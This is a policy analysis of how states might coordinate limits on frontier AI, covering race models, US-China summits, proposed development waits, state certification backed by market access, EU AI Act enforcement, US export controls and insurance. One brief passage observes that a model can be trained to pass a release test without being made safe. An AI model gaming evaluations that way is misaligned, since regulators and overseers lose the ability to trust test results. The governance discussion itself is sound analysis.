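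They are optimistic about inspection because they expect superintelligence projects to be large and easy to tell apart from ordinary AI work. They concede that limits on AI in general would be hard to verify, because military and civilian systems look alike and inspectors might learn secrets. But the line between superintelligence projects and ordinary AI work looks less clear now that companies sell their most capable general models to the public, since a training run for the next product could also be a step towards superintelligence.

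Some researchers expect states to adopt limits for their own protection. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either pause or accept a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the states think a catastrophe would be bad enough, each pauses whatever the other does. If they think it would be less bad, they may pause only if they trust each other, or may race out of fear of being overtaken. When one state is well ahead, it may pause because it expects to win anyway, while the other keeps racing because it sees a chance to catch up.

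Roussel and colleagues think the first outcome is becoming more plausible because more people fear losing control of AI. They cite letters from leading scientists and a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is shown to be safe. The letters and poll are evidence of what people want governments to do, but weaker evidence of how much danger the American and Chinese governments see, or whether either would stop first.

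Researchers also disagree about what China intends. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) observes that only Washington appears to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence. But Roussel and colleagues report that an American think tank points out that the chief executive of Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, announced more than $53 billion in investment and a plan to build superintelligence. If the American government believed the think tank, it would expect to lose a lot by holding back alone.

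### What the United States and China have agreed

The two governments have begun with the easiest parts of a standard. At a summit in September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to a White House statement reported in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). A shared term is a coordination standard in its simplest form. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that they also agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. The channel could help both sides avoid an accidental war, but it doesn't by itself oblige either to report accidents the other would never have noticed.

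Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America reported that the written statements released after the talks did not mention this agreement. In its own account, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as the columnist Catherine Thorbecke noted in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Neither government has explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved, as Ng reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even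 as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

A promise to keep humans involved may change little, since few commanders want to give up control of their weapons anyway. If it did require a real sacrifice, the other side would struggle to detect a breach, because a human who approves every AI suggestion within seconds is still involved in some sense.

The talks do not show whether the two countries are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. Governments in a stag hunt might start with small steps to build trust, but governments in a prisoner's dilemma could take the same steps because they give up so little by doing so. The talks are harder to reconcile with the view that each government already fears AI enough to limit it alone, since neither summit is reported to have produced a limit on training.

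### The letter and the proposed wait

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Fudenberg and Koh report more than 1,300 signatories by late September. That month, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk voiced support.

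The letter asks for tools that would let each side check whether the other had slowed down, which fits the view that the problem is trust. But support for a joint slowdown is weak evidence against a prisoner's dilemma, since the players in that game would also prefer joint restraint to a race. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company would keep going even if it knew its rivals had stopped, whereas a company held back only by distrust would stop too. We can't tell which a company would do from its signature or speeches, and Anthropic had dropped its own promise to pause only months before.

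In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposes legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, and let the government block risky training. It would also make a company wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

Suppose a company produces one new generation of models a year, has to wait 90 days each time and can do no useful development in the meantime. Each cycle grows from 365 to 455 days, so progress slows by about 20%. At two generations a year, progress slows by about 33%. The wait therefore slows progress by a larger percentage as development speeds up, which is when safety researchers are most likely to fall behind.

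An enforced national law could largely solve the problem among companies within one country, because none could gain by skipping the wait, but it would not bind foreign rivals. A foreign company that was 180 days behind and did not wait could catch up over two 90-day waits. The objection that rivals will press ahead is therefore much more serious between countries than between American companies. How serious it is depends on the length of the lead and on whether the foreign government would accept a similar rule.

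David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to benefit itself, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Fudenberg and Koh mention other critics who warned, before the plan appeared, that government intervention could mainly protect established companies' profits. The criticism is more plausible for the risk assessments and outside tests than for the wait. Assessments and tests cost a small company more relative to its size, so they could discourage newcomers. The wait would fall first on whichever company had the strongest model, so it seems poorly suited to protecting a leader. It could still help the leaders as a group if newcomers also had to wait at every stage.

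The opposite objection is that 90 days may be too short. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that holds back waits until safety research or its rival has caught up, however long that takes, and models already in use remain dangerous in the meantime. A fixed wait ends on schedule even if researchers have learned nothing. Barnett and Scher, writing before Amodei's plan, would let work resume only when experts had good reason to expect that it would not end in catastrophe. Their condition addresses the danger more directly, but states must agree on when it has been met. A fixed wait is much easier to check, provided that inspectors can tell when a company has started using one model to build the next.

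## Whether market access could make a costly AI standard worth following

A release test or a waiting period would be easier to enforce if a country that ignored it lost customers or access to chips. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a regime based on that threat. An International AI Organization would certify states, rather than companies, if their rules met a common minimum. Members would refuse imports that contain AI from uncertified states and could also refuse to sell those states advanced chips.

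### How the proposal would work

Governments would first agree on the minimum standard. In Trager and colleagues' version, each state would require a licence to develop or release any model trained with more than a set amount of computing, for example 10²⁴ calculations. Companies that train such models would also need a licence, as would data centres with more than about 1,000 AI chips. These data centres could not sell computing power to unlicensed companies or projects.

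Each state would write these rules into its own law and supervise its own companies. A state with too few experts could ask the new organization to monitor companies for it, but would still have to impose the penalties itself. The organization would then audit each state's laws and its ability to enforce them, and decide whether to certify that state.

The certificate would be valuable because members would ban products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states. A car maker that used such AI to design its cars could lose export markets, so the penalty would reach well beyond AI companies. Many exporters would have a reason to press their government to comply.

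In a stricter version, a state could keep its own certificate only if it enforced these bans. This addresses a weakness of the three-state example, where the complying states preferred to tolerate an offender. Suppose a member would lose $2 billion a year by refusing to trade with an uncertified state, but $10 billion a year by losing its certificate. It would then do better to enforce the ban. But if the largest members left and its trade with the rest was worth only $1 billion a year, it would do better to leave too. Trager and colleagues concede that the exit of one key state could set off such a cascade.

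The plan covers only civilian AI, so a government that wanted to avoid the rules could move a project into its armed forces or intelligence services.

### What it borrows from aviation, shipping and finance

The audits of states, and the use of market access to back them up, come from aviation. The idea of writing enforcement into national law, so that officials can act without a new political decision each time, comes from shipping.

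The third model is the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries set up in 1989 to fight money laundering. Its assessors check whether a state has the right laws and whether its authorities achieve 11 defined outcomes, and it publicly lists states with weak controls. Trager and colleagues report that 76% of countries complied with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. They add that trends in money laundering are hard to measure, so it is less clear how much crime the rules prevented.

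They also point out that the number of civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, even though passenger numbers grew several thousandfold. This is weak evidence that certifying states makes flying safer, because aircraft improved greatly over those 75 years and ICAO's regular audits began only in 1999.

Trager and colleagues propose certifying states partly to protect secrets. International inspectors who examined the most advanced models could learn how to build them, so only the home regulator would inspect the companies. But the home government would then be like a flag state. The international auditors would be checking the regulator, and a regulator can score well in an audit while results remain poor, as happened with pilots' English.

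Trade law is probably a smaller obstacle. Trager and colleagues argue that existing agreements allow such bans when they protect safety or national security and do not discriminate arbitrarily between countries.

### What an inspector could see

A port inspector can look for a ballast tank, but an official who examines a finished AI model cannot see how its developer trained it. The computing power used in training is the easiest part to check. Scholefield and colleagues cite research that calls computing power "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", since it depends on physical chips from a few suppliers. Regulators might be able to confirm that a project ran on the hardware its developer declared.

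Computing is only a rough guide to danger, though, and any fixed limit goes out of date. Suppose that each year better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given ability. A model that takes 10²⁵ calculations today would take about 6 × 10²³ in four years, which is below Trager and colleagues' example threshold. Regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold, and each cut would bring in more companies. Scholefield and colleagues describe proposals to review the threshold at least once a year, or even every couple of months.

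United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* proposes that developers keep auditable records of how they train, test and monitor their models, as a condition of market access. These records could fill some of the gaps, but developers could falsify them, as some ships' crews do with oil record books, so inspectors would need a second source, such as the data centre's own logs.

A tanker has to call at a port to earn money, but a developer can profit from a model without selling it, by using it to write software or to help build the next model. The proposed licences would cover such a model because they apply to development as well as release. But foreign customs officials would never encounter it, so enforcement would depend entirely on the home government.

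**Models that anyone can download.** Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that a developer loses control of a model's weights once it publishes them. Khawam thinks export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. An importing country could stop its businesses from selling services built on an uncertified model, since a business has a known address and customers. It could do little about a criminal group that had already downloaded the model, especially since running a model takes far less computing than training one.

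**Tests that an unsafe model can pass.** Ballast tanks reduced pollution even if the crew did not care about it, but a developer can train a model to pass a release test without making it safe. If market access depends on the result, the developer has a stronger reason to pass the test than to make the model safe.

A closer equivalent to the ballast tank would be a requirement that itself reduces the danger, such as secure storage for model weights or the data centres' duty to turn away unlicensed projects. Inspectors could check either one. These measures would make theft and secret training harder, but would not stop a licensed model from misbehaving.

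### Certificates, gatekeepers and losses

A certificate for a whole country would be easy to issue but hard to use against a single offender. Port officials can detain one ship, and the EU can ban one airline. But under the basic plan, if one company broke the rules and its government did nothing, members would have to either tolerate the breach or cut off every company in the country. Trager and colleagues suggest optional checks on individual companies, but warn that these could make the state's certificate less valuable.

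Tanker owners had to satisfy several independent gatekeepers. An AI developer also depends on others, such as chip makers, data centre operators and customers, and any of them could in principle ask for proof that the developer had followed the standard. But some of them are not independent of AI developers. Google, Microsoft and Amazon run many of the largest data centres, and they also develop AI models or own stakes in companies that do.

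Whether losing market access would cost a developer more than it saves by ignoring the standard depends on how much the standard requires. Suppose a developer makes $20 billion a year in profit, spread evenly across its markets. This figure and the costs in the next table are invented.

| What the standard requires | Cost to the developer per year | Share of its profits that members must be able to cut off |
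|---|---|---|
| Tests and reports | $1 billion | More than 5% |
| A delay before each release | $4 billion | More than 20% |
| A limit on training | $15 billion | More than 75% |

A few medium-sized markets acting together could enforce the tests and reports, but not a limit on training. The calculation also covers only the company's interests. A government that expects AI to decide who wins its next war may accept large commercial losses, and could compensate the company for them.

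### Who could refuse the United States or China

The United States could press other countries to accept the tanker equipment rule because their ships needed access to its ports. With AI, the countries that host the leading developers also control the main markets and much of the chip supply. Private investment in AI in 2022 was about $47 billion in the United States, $13 billion in China and $4 billion in third-placed Britain, according to figures that Trager and colleagues reproduce.

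A small country without a certificate would lose a great deal if the United States refused its products. If the small country refused American products, the United States would lose little, while the small country's own businesses would lose tools that their competitors still had. The threat of losing market access therefore works best against countries that are unlikely to build the most dangerous systems.

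The strongest states may still want the regime for their own reasons. Trager and colleagues note that the permanent members of the UN Security Council share an interest in preventing catastrophes and in keeping smaller groups from using AI to threaten them. The United States and China might therefore agree to restrict everyone else. This could slow the spread of dangerous models, but it would leave nobody to enforce the standard against those two countries.

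Enforcing a standard by refusing market access hurts each country less as more countries join, as it did for ports. If the EU alone refused an American model, European companies would fall behind their rivals in Japan and Britain. If all three refused it, that disadvantage would disappear, although American companies would still have the model.

Acting together has some political support. Finland and Norway have led a call for an international body to monitor AI safety, which 20 other countries signed and the EU backed (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). The American government opposes international regulation of AI. The EU renewed its push for a global agreement after that government's setback in the November midterm elections (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). But a government gives up very little by supporting a monitoring body. It would give up far more by refusing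 a popular American product, and could face American tariffs in return.

No country makes advanced AI chips alone. American companies such as Nvidia design most of them, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. The Netherlands or Taiwan could in theory sell only to countries that follow a safety standard, but neither is likely to threaten to cut off the United States, because ASML's machines contain American parts and Taiwan relies on American military support.

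China has more freedom to do so because it refines most of the world's rare earths, which many high-technology industries need. It announced broad export controls on them in October 2025 and suspended the controls the next month, after a deal with the United States. Even the United States can evidently be pressured through its supplies. But China was bargaining over trade, and a government with this power could just as easily use it to resist a safety standard.

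### What the European Union's rules have done

The EU has few of the leading AI developers but a large market, so it is the best available test of whether a government can influence developers based elsewhere by controlling access to its market. Its AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, puts extra duties on providers of the most advanced models, and any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations is presumed to be one. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers, wherever they are based. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

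A company with a turnover of $30 billion could therefore be fined up to $900 million. If a fifth of its sales were in the EU, a year's exclusion would cost it $6 billion in revenue. Exclusion is the stronger threat, but it would also hurt the European businesses that use the model, which makes the Commission less likely to carry it out.

Companies can show that they meet their duties by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that signed all of it, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports that Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty and measures that went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". No Chinese company was among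 the early signatories, according to TechInformed.

Companies that signed the EU code of practice could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Those that refused are still bound by the law and have to prove their compliance another way. So market access probably helped persuade companies to sign. It is less clear how much it changed what they do, since several of the largest signatories already had their own safety frameworks.

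The EU has begun enforcing its AI Act by asking companies for information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*), and by late November the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of recent safety incidents. Campaigners and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, were urging the Commission to move on to evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market. They also complained that the most demanding duties rely on companies' own declarations and that the EU needs more capacity to check those declarations. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

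The Act's rules for advanced models went ahead on time, but the EU has postponed other parts. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported that the rules for certain high-risk uses of AI have been delayed until December 2027, and those for high-risk AI built into regulated products until August 2028.

The EU's influence abroad may depend on which stage of development a rule covers. If a rule requires a precaution during training, a developer that sells the same model everywhere will take that precaution for all its customers. But if it requires a test before release, the developer can launch elsewhere first and bring the model to Europe later.

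### American controls on chips and models

The United States has required licences for exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. For years, Chinese companies could still rent such chips in data centres abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to chips abroad entirely.

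A chip ban can evidently cause a large loss. But the American controls are meant to hold back a rival, so China would not get the chips by adopting a stricter safety standard. A penalty gives a state a reason to comply only if complying would end the penalty. The rules have also changed for commercial reasons. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, one of its more powerful chips, to approved Chinese customers if the American government received 25% of the revenue. Trager and colleagues propose making certification necessary but not sufficient for buying chips, so a state could meet the standard and still be denied them.

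In 2026 the American government began to restrict its own companies' models as well. On 12 June it forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models (Lee, 2026, *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*). *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department used export controls to do this and that the models returned on 1 July. The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a ban on foreigners using one of the models, Claude Fable 5.

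Two weeks after the withdrawal, OpenAI confirmed that it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations that the government had vetted. It said this should not become the "long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). Both companies complied, so a willing government can evidently close the market to a developer on its own territory within days, without a treaty or foreign inspectors.

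It was much harder to tell what the companies had to do to get their models approved. An executive order that June said it did not authorise "mandatory governmental licensing", as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out. In July a White House official denied that the government approves releases, while CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the government was deciding who could use the models.

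The administration completed a framework for testing in early August but did not publish it. In *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, Ramkumar (2026) reported that the administration asks American developers to submit closed models with the strongest hacking abilities before release. Testing is voluntary, but executives said skipping it would be risky. Models with downloadable weights are exempt if an American company makes them, although no one can recall those models after release.

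Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the system arbitrary and suggested that the June action had more to do with the government's dispute with Anthropic over military uses of Claude than with safety. Outsiders can't easily judge that charge while the criteria are secret. If the standard were published, a government could more easily answer such suspicions, and companies would know what they had to change.

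Conner also asks whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, European or Japanese officials could not test the most capable American models before release. They would have to trust the American review or refuse the models without testing them.

### Insurance as a private gate

An insurer can refuse to cover a company that takes too many risks. But insurance can also make a company careless because the insurer will pay for the damage, a problem economists call moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) sets out when insurers reduce harm overall. Trout works for a company that insures AI and so has an interest in the answer, but the paper discusses failures as well as successes.

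Insurers can contribute most where a company would otherwise take too little care, often because it could not pay for all the damage it might cause. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion a year, but the developer can lose only what it owns, so its own expected loss is $1 billion. It would therefore not spend $2.5 billion a year to remove the danger.

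Now suppose the law requires the company to carry $200 billion of insurance, which pays claims before the company has to use its own money. A fair premium would be $2 billion a year, on top of the $1 billion that the company still stands to lose. If the insurer stops charging the premium when the company takes the precaution, the company saves $3 billion by spending $2.5 billion.

The insurer must be able to tell whether the company took the precaution. Trout notes that in industries where insurance has reduced harm, insurers have enforced safety codes, audited customers, spread good practice and paid for safety research. In other industries, they have underpriced their policies to win business, or encouraged customers to follow rules only superficially and hide information. Trout expects insurance to be most useful against catastrophes that harm people other than the company's customers,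 because customers already punish a company for ordinary faults in its products.

For AI, Trout favours a single specialised insurer that would cover a few leading developers against the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. Ideally it would be a mutual, meaning that the developers it covers would own it. Members of a mutual share each other's losses, so each has a reason to want the others inspected. Trout thinks such an insurer is unlikely to appear unless governments make this insurance compulsory. Under Trout's proposal, a developer could not meet that requirement with an insurer that it alone owns.

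A national insurance requirement would apply only to developers under that country's law, but an importing country could also ask foreign developers for proof of insurance. Ports already require oil tankers to prove they are insured against pollution damage. Insurers would then have a reason to inspect developers in countries with lenient governments. To inspect them well, insurers would need to see training records and unreleased models. Even then, no insurer could pay for a catastrophe that destroyed the economy it operates in.
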